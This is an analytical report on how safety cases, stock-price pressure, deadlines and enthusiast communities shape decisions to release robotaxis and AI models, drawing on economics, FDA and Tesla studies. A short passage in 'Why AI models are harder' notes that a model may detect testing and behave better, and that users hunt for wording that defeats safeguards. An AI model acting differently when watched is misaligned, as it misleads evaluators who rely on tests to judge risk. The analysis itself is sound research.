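Engineers who can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving can write a safety case. For the airport shuttle, it might begin with the claim that the buses are acceptably safe to run without an attendant on one airport's service roads. They would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the buses detect people in the dark and stop safely if a sensor fails. They would support each one with track tests, simulations, fault analysis or the record of attended driving. They would also state their assumptions, such as a top speed of 15 miles an hour, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

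A safety case uses evidence that a simple count leaves out. For example, a low top speed reduces the harm from a collision even if the buses have never had one. Reviewers can also reject a single step in the argument if, say, the engineers tested the sensors only in dry weather. Most importantly, the company can finish the case before release. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies for much the same reason, though they warned that some uncertainty would remain.

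The safety case method doesn't set how much evidence each step needs. A simulation, for example, includes only the situations its designers thought of, and someone has to decide when it includes enough. The company usually writes the safety case itself and wants to conclude that the system is safe. If it is behind schedule, it can accept a slightly weaker argument at each of many steps without openly lowering its standard.

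Companies can limit the influence of hype and investor expectations by setting their safety criteria in advance and paying independent reviewers to argue that the system is dangerous. Waymo says it uses its safety case to claim that a system is "safe enough", then checks that process against the crash record. If earlier safety cases correctly predicted few injuries, the next one deserves more trust.

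### Why AI models are harder

Road safety researchers measure crashes per mile because a car that drives twice as far has roughly twice as many chances to crash. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. They could measure failures per conversation, per user or per hour of unattended work, and each would give a different rate. Counting tasks would treat suggesting a recipe the same as spending ten hours reorganising a company's servers, which gives a model far more chances to cause harm.

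If a laboratory runs 3 million test conversations and the model never gives dangerous help, the same formula puts the upper limit at one dangerous answer per million conversations. With a billion customer conversations a month, that result is consistent with up to 1,000 dangerous answers a month. Even this limit assumes that customers behave like the testers. Unlike drivers, who rarely try to crash their own cars, some users of AI models search for wording that defeats the safeguards, and they can share it once they find it.

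The worst outcomes, such as AI-assisted epidemics, are too severe for anyone to wait for several and estimate a rate, and there is no human rate like the 1.09 figure to compare it with. Laboratories therefore measure substitutes, such as how well a model answers questions that a weapon-maker might ask. Someone must then judge how much risk the score implies.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. A longer test would then give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test, rather than in real use. Thomas's condition that the test has to resemble real use therefore still applies, however long a laboratory tests.

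A safety case can avoid some of these problems if the laboratory shows that a model is too weak to cause a given harm. That becomes harder to show as models improve, so the laboratory has to rely more on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. AI laboratories therefore have more room for judgement than robotaxi companies, and outsiders have fewer ways to show that a laboratory declared a model safe too early.

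### The cost of waiting

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves have quantified Musk's argument that holding back a safer system leads to more deaths. Their model, described in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares early and late introduction. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve quickly and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios the researchers examined.

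RAND's model assumes that the first cars are safer than human drivers. By the method in Kalra's earlier paper, proving a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 2,300 years for her 100-car fleet. Nobody could therefore use death counts to follow the policy of releasing cars as soon as they are 10% safer. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold. It also discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

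Stilgoe reports that Musk put the case more simply: "Do the math." The math is easy once the crash rates are known. Waymo has calculated that its service prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. That estimate rests on a measured record, so it is a serious reason not to delay expansion in similar conditions. A company that has not yet released anything has no such record.

Early release can also cause deaths indirectly. Kalra warned that a public backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths over time. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

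Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use, with rules that regulators revise as results come in. The harm from a mistaken safety claim depends heavily on the size of the first release. If self-driving cars were twice as deadly as human drivers and drove around the clock at 25 miles an hour, 100 of them would cause about one extra death every four years, and a million would cause about 2,400 a year.

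## How share prices and earnings targets act on safety decisions

The people who decide whether to release a system usually own shares in the company or hold options to buy them. Their board may also base their pay partly on the share price, as Tesla's board has done for Musk, and may dismiss them if the price falls far enough. Stock-price feedback is the effect of the share price, or of managers' expectations about it, on what a company does. Economists have studied it mostly in relation to profits, takeovers and factory injuries, and hardly at all in relation to AI. Their work is relevant to the argument's third premise, that investors reward visible progress and penalise delay.

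### Borrowing from next year

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price can be short-sighted even when investors see through any trick that raises this year's profits. Many economists in the 1980s had thought that such managers would look after the company's future because investors wouldn't be fooled.

In Stein's model, a company's yearly profit has a lasting part, which changes slowly, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total. High profits this year tend to be followed by high profits later, so investors pay more for the shares when profits rise. The manager can raise this year's profit by secretly borrowing from next year's, for example by neglecting clients who would have stayed loyal. Each extra dollar borrowed reduces next year's profit by more than the last, and the total reduction is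 more than the amount borrowed plus ordinary interest, so the company is worth most if the manager borrows nothing.

The manager expects to sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price and to keep the rest. They borrow until

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r],

where c′(b) is the cost next year of borrowing one more dollar, r is the return investors require, and α is the weight they give to this year's profit when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. Suppose instead that r is 10%, the manager sells a tenth of the shares and α is one half. The right-hand side is then about 1.83, so the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now. With no shares to sell, the limit would be $1.10.

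Investors in the model can do this calculation too, so they subtract the borrowed amount from reported profits and price the shares correctly. The manager still can't stop borrowing, because investors would keep subtracting the usual amount and conclude that the business had got worse. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Everyone would gain if managers never borrowed and investors never suspected them of it, but once investors trusted managers that far, any manager could fool them by borrowing.

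All of this requires that investors can't see the borrowing. Stein expects managers to cut spending that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs, and to spare visible investments such as a new factory. Stein doesn't discuss safety testing, but much of it seems to be spending of the kind managers would cut. An outsider who learns that an AI laboratory has delayed a model by six weeks can't easily tell whether the staff are looking for dangerous behaviour or waiting for more computers.

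Stein notes that the model may apply less well to young technology companies. Investors can learn little about these companies' future from their current profits, so α is small. But investors still need something to judge them by, and a product launch or the removal of a safety driver may take the place that profits have in an older firm. Managers would then be tempted to bring forward launches instead of profits.

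Stein's π can also stand for a company's need to sell new shares. A low share price matters more to a company that needs money next month than to one with enough cash to ignore the price for a year. Several AI laboratories have repeatedly raised money while making losses, and Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing in late 2026, so this version of the model may describe them better than the one about a manager's personal shareholding.

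### A delay that investors can't interpret

This example, with invented numbers, applies the same reasoning to a late release. A company is about to launch a driverless service when its engineers find a fault. Releasing now would reduce the company's long-run value by an expected $20 million, while delaying to fix the fault would cost $5 million. A manager who cared only about the long run would delay.

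Investors don't know about the fault, only that the launch is late. In their experience, half of late launches involve a repair that costs 5 and the other half involve a failing project that costs 55, so they mark the company down by the average, 30. If the company releases on time, they see nothing wrong and today's price doesn't change.

| | Effect on today's price | Effect on long-run value |
|---|---|---|
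| Release now | 0 | −20 |
| Delay, reason hidden | −30 | −5 |
| Delay, reason verified | −5 | −5 |

The manager gives weight w to today's price and 1 − w to long-run value. Releasing is worth −20(1 − w) to the manager, and delaying is worth −30w − 5(1 − w). The manager therefore prefers to release when w exceeds 1/3, that is, when today's price gets more than a third of the weight.

Now suppose the company lets an outside examiner confirm the fault, and investors believe the examiner and mark the shares down by only 5. Delaying costs the manager 5 whatever w is, and releasing looks better only when w exceeds 3/4. A manager who gives equal weight to today's price and the long run would release the faulty system in the earlier case but fix it in this one.

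The investors' markdown of 30 is right on average, but a company with a good reason for delay suffers because so many others have bad ones. Urging investors to take a longer view would help little, because the markdown doesn't come from foolishness or impatience.

The illustration leaves out the manager's beliefs about the risk. A manager who mistakenly believed the expected loss was 4 would release the system even if w were zero. An outsider who knew only the release date couldn't tell this manager from one protecting the share price.

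### When the price is already too high

Stein was arguing partly against Michael Jensen, a Harvard economist who had claimed in 1986 that managers were short-sighted mainly when they cared too little about the share price. After the technology crash of the early 2000s, Jensen described how a company could ruin itself by defending its share price.

Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, calls shares overvalued when the company can't deliver, except by luck, the performance that would justify their price. Jensen compares running such a company to taking heroin, because it feels wonderful at first. Managers often realise the shares are overvalued before investors do. If the chief executive admits this, the price will fall, and Jensen imagines the board replying, "If you can't do it we will get someone who can". So the chief executive looks for actions that resemble growth, such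 as buying other companies with the overpriced shares or starting ventures that investors like, and this may lead to fraud.

Jensen's main example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The stock market valued it at $70 billion at its peak, but Jensen guesses that it was really worth about $30 billion. Its managers destroyed the sound business by trying to defend the other $40 billion, which would have disappeared anyway. The telecoms company Nortel bought 19 firms between 1997 and 2001 for more than $33 billion, paying for many of them with its own shares. It closed down most of what it had bought after those shares had fallen by 95%.

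Hype could have the same effect on a safety decision. Suppose investors price a robotaxi company's shares on the assumption that it will launch a driverless service next year, but its engineers expect to need three years. The shares are overvalued in Jensen's sense, and the managers could delay the fall in price by declaring the system safe early. Jensen's cases involve takeovers and accounting, so this example extends his theory and is not one of its findings.

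Jensen's theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe a company's true value. The $30 billion figure for Enron is a guess, and Jensen concedes that some of the evidence on takeovers is also consistent with the early purchases having made sense. A high share price can make it easier to delay a release, because the company can raise money cheaply and pay for another year of testing. Jensen emphasises the opposite danger, that companies spend cheaply raised money on bad projects. Either could be true of a given company, depending on whether its investors expect a release by a certain date.

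### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

Shareholders can lose a lot of money when a company narrowly misses an earnings forecast. When eBay missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell by 22%. The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give this example in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, published on CLS Blue Sky Blog. They wanted to know whether managers trying to avoid such a miss let safety decline.

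Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched companies' profits with the injuries their US workplaces reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. The data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly records for individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel couldn't directly observe the pressure to meet earnings forecasts, so they looked at companies that met a forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these companies are more likely than others to have strained to get there.

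The median workplace in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, against 3.69 in the other companies. Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12% after allowing for other differences between the companies. Injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts in discretionary spending, which suggests that people were working faster or longer and that companies were saving on things like training and supervision. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so the researchers inferred those savings from a broader category of costs.

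The relationship was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and among companies that depended on government contracts, where a poor safety record can rule out a bid. In each case, injuries were more expensive or harder for managers to overlook.

The study doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because companies that just meet their forecasts could differ from others in some way the researchers didn't measure. It also concerns everyday conduct in factories and warehouses. Decisions to release an AI system are rarer, and more senior people usually discuss them at length. They may pay more attention to safety than a supervisor does on a busy shift.

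*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, which appears to contradict the previous finding. The study tested whether analysts increase injuries by adding to short-term pressure or reduce them by monitoring companies and asking awkward questions. It used 31,336 yearly workplace records from the same OSHA programme. Moving from a company with relatively few analysts (the 25th percentile) to one with relatively many (the 75th) was associated with a fall of 1.27 in the injury rate, or 16.4% of the average.

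Analysts may prefer to follow well-run companies, so to isolate the effect of analyst coverage on safety, Bradley and colleagues used closures and mergers of brokerage firms, which left some companies with one fewer analyst for reasons unrelated to their factories. Workplaces whose owners lost coverage this way then had injury rates 33.2% higher than similar workplaces whose owners hadn't. Companies with more analysts were also more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay contract, and their managers discussed safety with investors more often.

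The two findings can both be true. Caskey and Ozel measured how close a company came to its earnings target, while Bradley and colleagues measured how many analysts followed it, and their result held after they controlled for companies that just met their forecasts. Analysts' attention generally makes a company's factories safer, but a company with many analysts can still cut corners on safety in a quarter when it is one cent short of its target.

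Research on stock-market listing is similarly divided. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry found that safety at American coal mines deteriorated dramatically under listed owners, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2023) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. They attribute this to closer attention from regulators and the press, and report that when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies. Listing apparently brings both pressure and scrutiny, and which matters more depends on whether anyone is in a position to notice danger.

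Analysts can count injuries because American employers had to record them. Analysts who follow AI laboratories have no comparable data, and would notice a late model much more easily than a shortened test. The monitoring that Bradley and colleagues found may therefore be weaker for AI, while the pressure remains. Robotaxi companies fall in between, since outsiders can see many of their crashes but few of their internal tests.

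### Drug approvals near a deadline

The closest evidence on how deadlines affect safety decisions comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs are safe and effective enough to sell, so its approvals resemble decisions to release AI systems. A 1992 law gave the agency extra money from drug companies' fees in return for faster reviews. The FDA had to review 90% of drugs on time, which meant within six months for urgent drugs and within twelve months, later cut to ten, for the rest.

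Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950. Under the new law, which set deadlines for FDA decisions, an urgent drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such jump before the law. Among 337 of the more recent drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with the others.

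Carpenter and colleagues controlled for each drug's urgency and novelty, because difficult drugs might take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline. They also compared drugs approved just before deadlines with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law existed, and got similar results. They suspect the harm comes in the last weeks, when reviewers settle the label warnings and the plans for managing risks.

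In 2008, Carpenter first reported a link between drug approvals made shortly before FDA deadlines and later safety problems, but the original figures contained mistakes. After the FDA pointed them out, Carpenter acknowledged errors, said the FDA's own records also contained some, and stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. These are about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so reclassifying three or four would noticeably change the comparison. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later disputed the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*.

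*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals cluster around certain dates even when no rule sets a deadline. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators granted 18.64% of approvals in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while the Asian countries showed the reverse. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a yearly quota wouldn't explain a rush in December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before these dates.

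Drugs approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs. The European estimate is statistically significant, but the American one narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications for the December rush. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug, but the American result held up when the researchers adjusted for each drug's market size.

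"Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems" estimates that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It doesn't establish whether patients were worse off overall, because it couldn't count those who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, a looser review might do more good than harm, but that wouldn't be a reason to loosen it only at Christmas. One remedy the paper proposes is a "holding tank", in which regulators review a drug approved during a rush again in January before it goes on sale. A company could do the same with an AI release that its safety board approved in the final week before a promised date.

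These were regulators' deadlines, not investors'. FDA reviewers don't own shares in the companies whose drugs they approve, and nobody in the December study was defending a stock price, so the results don't directly support the premise about investors. If anything, they make it harder to test, because the date alone might explain why a safety claim arrives just before a promised release. Cohen and colleagues also describe an imbalance in what people can see. Everyone can see an approval at once, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear, and nobody ever sees the harm that a refusal prevented. A manager deciding whether to delay an AI model faces the same imbalance, along with financial pressure.

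### Share prices around AI releases

Economists have begun to measure how markets react to AI model releases. They use event studies, which compare prices shortly before and after an event and attribute the unusual part of the change to the event.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, September 2026) sorted listed companies by their exposure to AI, measured by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use. In the five days around releases by the leading laboratories, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. After the usual adjustments for other influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9%, with weaker statistical evidence. Investors evidently treated these releases as good news for some companies. But most of the companies in the study don't build AI models, and the most positively exposed industry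 was retail.

Bond markets also react to AI model releases, though the reason is unclear. A 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US interest rates fell around the release of leading models. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 47 releases in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), separating closed models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Rates fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero.

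These interest rate movements can be interpreted as effects of the releases only if release dates are random with respect to everything else that moves rates, an assumption Björkegren states openly. That assumption may fail if companies choose dates partly to suit funding or market conditions. An event study that assumes random release dates therefore can't serve as evidence about why companies chose them.

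Shares in AI companies can fall sharply when another company releases a model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the releases of two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 was unusually cheap to build and run, and in January 2025 investors concluded from it that the industry might need fewer chips. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models in both performance and price. Shares in two competing Chinese laboratories, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1% over the days of the release, and American developers responded by quickly releasing models of their own. Taboga presents the price changes only as description because other events could also have affected share prices. Companies were reporting their profits in both periods, and the second period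 overlapped with a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

If the fall in Zhipu AI's share price was even partly a response to Kimi K3, a laboratory can lose much of its value without missing any of its own deadlines. This fits the rival explanation that companies hurry because of competitors rather than their own promises, but it does not show that any of them shortened its safety tests.

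None of this work measured safety or could easily have done so. An event study of releases can't show whether a company skipped tests or knew of faults. It also reveals little about delay, because the companies in the sample did release their models. Investors usually expect a launch, so the price change on the day reflects only what surprised them. A better test would be to collect announced delays and compare how investors reacted to those that companies attributed to safety and to the others. That would show whether the actual markdown is closer to the illustration's 30 or its 5.

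### Google's Bard announcement

Investors have punished at least one AI company heavily for a mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the new year many people were asking whether it threatened Google's search business. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, opening it to selected testers and promising wider access within weeks. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

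A Google advertisement showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, the day Google held a presentation about AI in Paris. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% that day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

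Carelessness may not explain all of the $100 billion fall in Google's market value. Investors had just seen Microsoft's presentation, and some found Google's thin by comparison, so part of the fall may have reflected concern that Google was behind. The error itself was harmless, but it damaged confidence in Google's ability to compete.

Google released Bard soon after the mistake in its advertisement. On 21 March it opened the product to users in the United States and Britain through a waiting list, calling it an experiment. By the middle of May, after the company had shown a range of new AI products, Alphabet's shares were above their level before the mistake. A manager at another company could equally have concluded that companies should check their advertisements more carefully or that they should release products sooner.

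### The price of an accident

A defender of financial markets can reply that managers who care about the share price have every reason to prevent accidents, because accidents cost shareholders money. There is good evidence that accidents do cost shareholders money. Cohn and Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. BP's share price roughly halved in about two months after the explosion on its Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people in 2010.

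In the same study, Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose when companies took on more debt or ran short of cash, even though injuries made those companies less valuable. Managers who need money now may accept a larger cost later, much as they do in Stein's model.

In the illustration, the expected loss from releasing includes the penalty for accidents. If that loss were 60 instead of 20, a manager would release only when w exceeded about 0.65, rather than 1/3, so the prospect of punishment clearly helps. Letting investors verify the reason for a delay helps slightly more, raising the threshold to 0.75 without any increase in the penalty.

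Company buyouts offer a hint that verifying safety matters in practice. When private-equity firms take a listed company off the stock market, its injury rate tends to fall over the next two years, according to research described in UCLA Anderson Review. The company no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet. Its new owners also plan to sell it, and they know that buyers will check its safety record first.

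Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, which limits how much the threat of a falling share price can discourage a company from taking risks. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a system with a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $1 billion, because their shares can only fall to zero. A robotaxi crash does far less harm, so the resulting fall in the company's market value can easily exceed the harm to the victims. But for the worst outcomes that AI laboratories test for, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, even investors who estimated the risk perfectly would reduce the company's market value by only a fraction of the expected harm to the rest of the world.

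## Fans and small shareholders

Some people reward a company for announcing a release partly because they like the company. A supporter community is a group of people who identify with a company or product, follow its news closely and encourage one another to back it. Some members are retail investors, while others own no shares.

One person can support a company in several ways. Wccftech put the price of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" option at $10,000 in August 2021. An owner who had paid that was waiting for something she had already bought. If she also held Tesla shares, she gained when good news raised their price. If Tesla let her try unfinished software, she was an unpaid tester. She might also promote the software by posting her drives on YouTube and defend it by arguing with people who called it dangerous.

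Fans and small shareholders could bring a safety claim or release forward in several ways. Customers demand access. Shareholders who buy after an announcement raise the share price, which gives managers a reason to make another. Fans who promote a self-driving car can post twenty smooth drives and leave out the bad one. Those who attack doubters make it more unpleasant to say in public that a system isn't ready. These roles can also conflict. A tester who owns shares is well placed to warn others about a serious fault, but the warning may cost her money.

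### Tesla's volunteer testers

In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected owners FSD Beta, a trial version of its driving software for city streets. According to *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), Tesla started with people such as presidents of owners' clubs, YouTubers and influencers, and then admitted drivers with high safety scores. By February 2023, Tesla had given access to at least 160,000 people. Tesla warned them by email that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

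This selection probably makes the software look safer than it would be with ordinary customers. Drivers with high safety scores are probably better at catching its mistakes, so they would have fewer crashes. Club presidents and YouTubers are also more likely than other owners to publicise a system they like.

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers online between February and June 2022. Their average age was 43, 91% were men and 82% had FSD Beta. Many took testing seriously. One used an app to shuffle a couple of hundred local addresses and drove between them in the evening, looking for situations the car couldn't handle. Others repeated fixed routes to compare software versions. These tests can find faults but can't give a failure rate, because drivers who look for problems will find more than a commuter would, while those who film a favourite route will find fewer.

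The interviews also suggest that drivers supervised the software more closely when it performed worse. Drivers said FSD Beta made so many mistakes that they gripped the wheel and watched constantly, and 25 of them said it increased their workload. With the older and smoother Autopilot, 22 described relying on it too much. One had made a weight from stacks of pennies to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. If FSD Beta improved enough to feel like Autopilot, its drivers might relax in the same way, and the testers' early vigilance would be a poor guide to how closely drivers would supervise it later.

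*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on these interviews to argue that misuse comes from structural conditions rather than individual recklessness. Nordhoff and colleagues are more cautious. They think some drivers knowingly broke the rules, and they didn't systematically study why. Their evidence is self-reported, and they recruited through online Tesla communities, so the interviewees were probably more enthusiastic than most owners.

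Faults in Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta became public despite fans' enthusiasm. In August 2021 a video showed version 9.2 trying to drive through road-closed barriers. Two days later Musk wrote that this version was "actually not great", though there is no evidence that he was responding to the video.

### The first robotaxi passengers

When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, charging $4.20 a ride and putting a human safety monitor in the front passenger seat, it again chose riders from the public. Hetzner (2025) reported that Tesla invited out-of-town influencers from the Tesla community, partly to minimise risk. According to Dezeen, they included the investor Sawyer Merritt and the YouTuber Chuck Cook.

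The passengers posted hours of video of trouble-free driving, but they also posted mistakes. Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025) collected videos of the mistakes from passengers and other people. One car spent about six seconds in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Others braked suddenly for no visible reason or let passengers out in the middle of the road. Reuters confirmed the locations of at least 11 videos that showed problems. Tesla had only about 10 to 20 cars in service, but nobody outside the company knew how many trips they had made, so the videos can't be used to calculate an error rate.

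Experts disagreed about the incidents, none of which caused an accident. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University hadn't expected so many problems on the first day. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton thought the cars had handled the situations very well, probably better than even good drivers would have.

Friendly passengers may have made the faults seem smaller. When Farzad Mesbahi, a former Tesla manager, asked his car to let him out early, it stopped in an intersection. He said afterwards that it should have known better, and his companion called this "opportunities for improvement". A stranger might have complained to the city. But Mesbahi and his companion did publish their video of the ride, which an ordinary passenger might not have filmed.

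Fortune (2025) reported that the US road safety regulator contacted Tesla the day after the launch because of the videos, so the company's own guests helped to start an official inquiry. Value the Markets' *Musk's 'robotaxis' draw regulatory scrutiny* reported that Tesla's shares rose 8% on the Monday after the launch and fell more than 2% on Tuesday, after news of the inquiry. They were still up nearly 6% over the two days. These figures cover all investors, so they don't show what the fans among them did. A professional analyst also played down the faults. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush, who had ridden in one of the cars, said Tesla would fix any issues.

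### Supporters who may not exist

Some of Tesla's online support came from software. In *Fanbois and Fanbots*, Kirsch and Chowdhury (2023) collected tweets from 2010 to 2020 that included Tesla's stock symbol as a "cashtag" ($TSLA) or a hashtag (#TSLA). They ran the 400 most active accounts in each group through Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks, and identified 186 likely bots created after Tesla's stock-market listing. Likely bots posted about 10% of the 4.3 million cashtag tweets and 23% of the hashtag tweets, which were far fewer.

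On 7 November 2013, after a third reported battery fire in a Tesla Model S and several days of poor share performance, someone created eight Twitter accounts within 70 minutes. All eight posted favourable messages about Tesla at three-hour intervals, and they produced nearly 25,000 cashtag tweets over the next seven years. The timing suggests that their creator wanted to counter the talk of fires. Kirsch and Chowdhury couldn't identify the creator, and they don't show that Tesla was involved. They also acknowledge that spammers may have created some of the other bots to reach a large audience. The paper discloses that Chowdhury owned Tesla shares.

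The published paper doesn't test whether the bots affected Tesla's share price, but an earlier version did look at prices. Tesla's shares rose by more than 1.4% in the week after each account appeared, according to Maryland Today's *Researcher Studies Tesla’s Twitter Bot Boost*, while the Los Angeles Times, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla-Supporting ‘Bots’*, put the rise at more than 2%. Kirsch said this wasn't yet a causal relationship. Tesla's share price rose roughly 150-fold between its first day of trading and the end of 2020, or about 0.9% a week, so most of a 1.4% rise would have appeared in a typical week without any bots. If people create bots after bad news, as in November 2013, some of the later rise may also be a recovery.

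*Machine Tweeting* (2026), a study of companies' tweets about their earnings, provides better evidence that bots can move prices. When bots spread these tweets, share prices rose briefly and then fell back. A manager who planned to sell shares or raise money that week could benefit from the rise. The study did not cover safety claims.

### Critics and what they stand to gain

Tesla also has an organised opposition. Many of its members use the tag $TSLAQ, which is Tesla's stock symbol plus Q, the letter that American markets have used to mark bankrupt companies. Some are short sellers, who profit if Tesla's share price falls. They have as much reason to exaggerate faults as shareholders have to excuse them, but they also have a reason to look for faults that nobody at the company wants to discuss. In 2021 one account with this tag accused Tesla of angling laser sensors downwards in a demonstration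 so that its cameras would compare well. Wccftech repeated the allegation without establishing whether it was true.

Safety campaigners can have commercial interests too. Shortly before the Austin launch, the Dawn Project staged a protest there in which a Tesla in self-driving mode hit a dummy crossing the road. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells software to carmakers. Whoever staged the test chose what to show, as a fan does with a video, so viewers also need to know how many times the car stopped for the dummy.

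Other criticism can be assessed without trusting the critic's motives. Reuters asked 11 independent traffic-safety researchers about Tesla's safety statistics for Full Self-Driving, and ten called them misleading, according to Electrek. After the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the supervised system, Mütze, in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, asked on behalf of the European Transport Safety Council whether anyone had tested it at night and how the RDW had assessed the risk of drivers relying on it too much. The RDW could answer those questions with test results.

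### When supporters don't get their way

Tesla's fans and managers usually both want an early release, so it is hard to tell whether the fans brought it forward. Their influence should be easier to see when they want something that the company or a regulator is reluctant to give.

By that test, Tesla's supporters have often failed. Tesla lets small shareholders submit questions for its earnings calls and vote on them. In October 2026, it skipped one of the five most popular questions, which asked about upgrades for older cars with a computer called HW3 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Owners who wanted unsupervised driving learned they would have to wait until the second quarter of 2027, and that it would work only inside Tesla's robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi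 zones*). In December, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth the following year. Minutes later, when one asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, he became more cautious (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

Tesla has also, in effect, asked its fans to hold a regulator to a promise that Tesla made on the regulator's behalf. In November 2025 its European account announced that the RDW had "committed" to approving the supervised system in February 2026. It urged followers to contact the agency and thank it, according to Carscoops. The RDW replied that February was only when it expected Tesla to show that the system met the standards.

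The RDW asked people to stop writing, saying that their messages took up its customer service's time and would have "no influence" on the schedule (Newsio, 2025). A regulator would probably deny being influenced whether or not it was true. But the approval came in April, two months after the date Tesla had announced, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), so the dates don't show that the campaign sped anything up. At a shareholder meeting, Musk had also encouraged customers to press European regulators, and enthusiasts flooded several agencies with emails. Some officials remained openly sceptical afterwards.

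### GPT-4o's return and retirement

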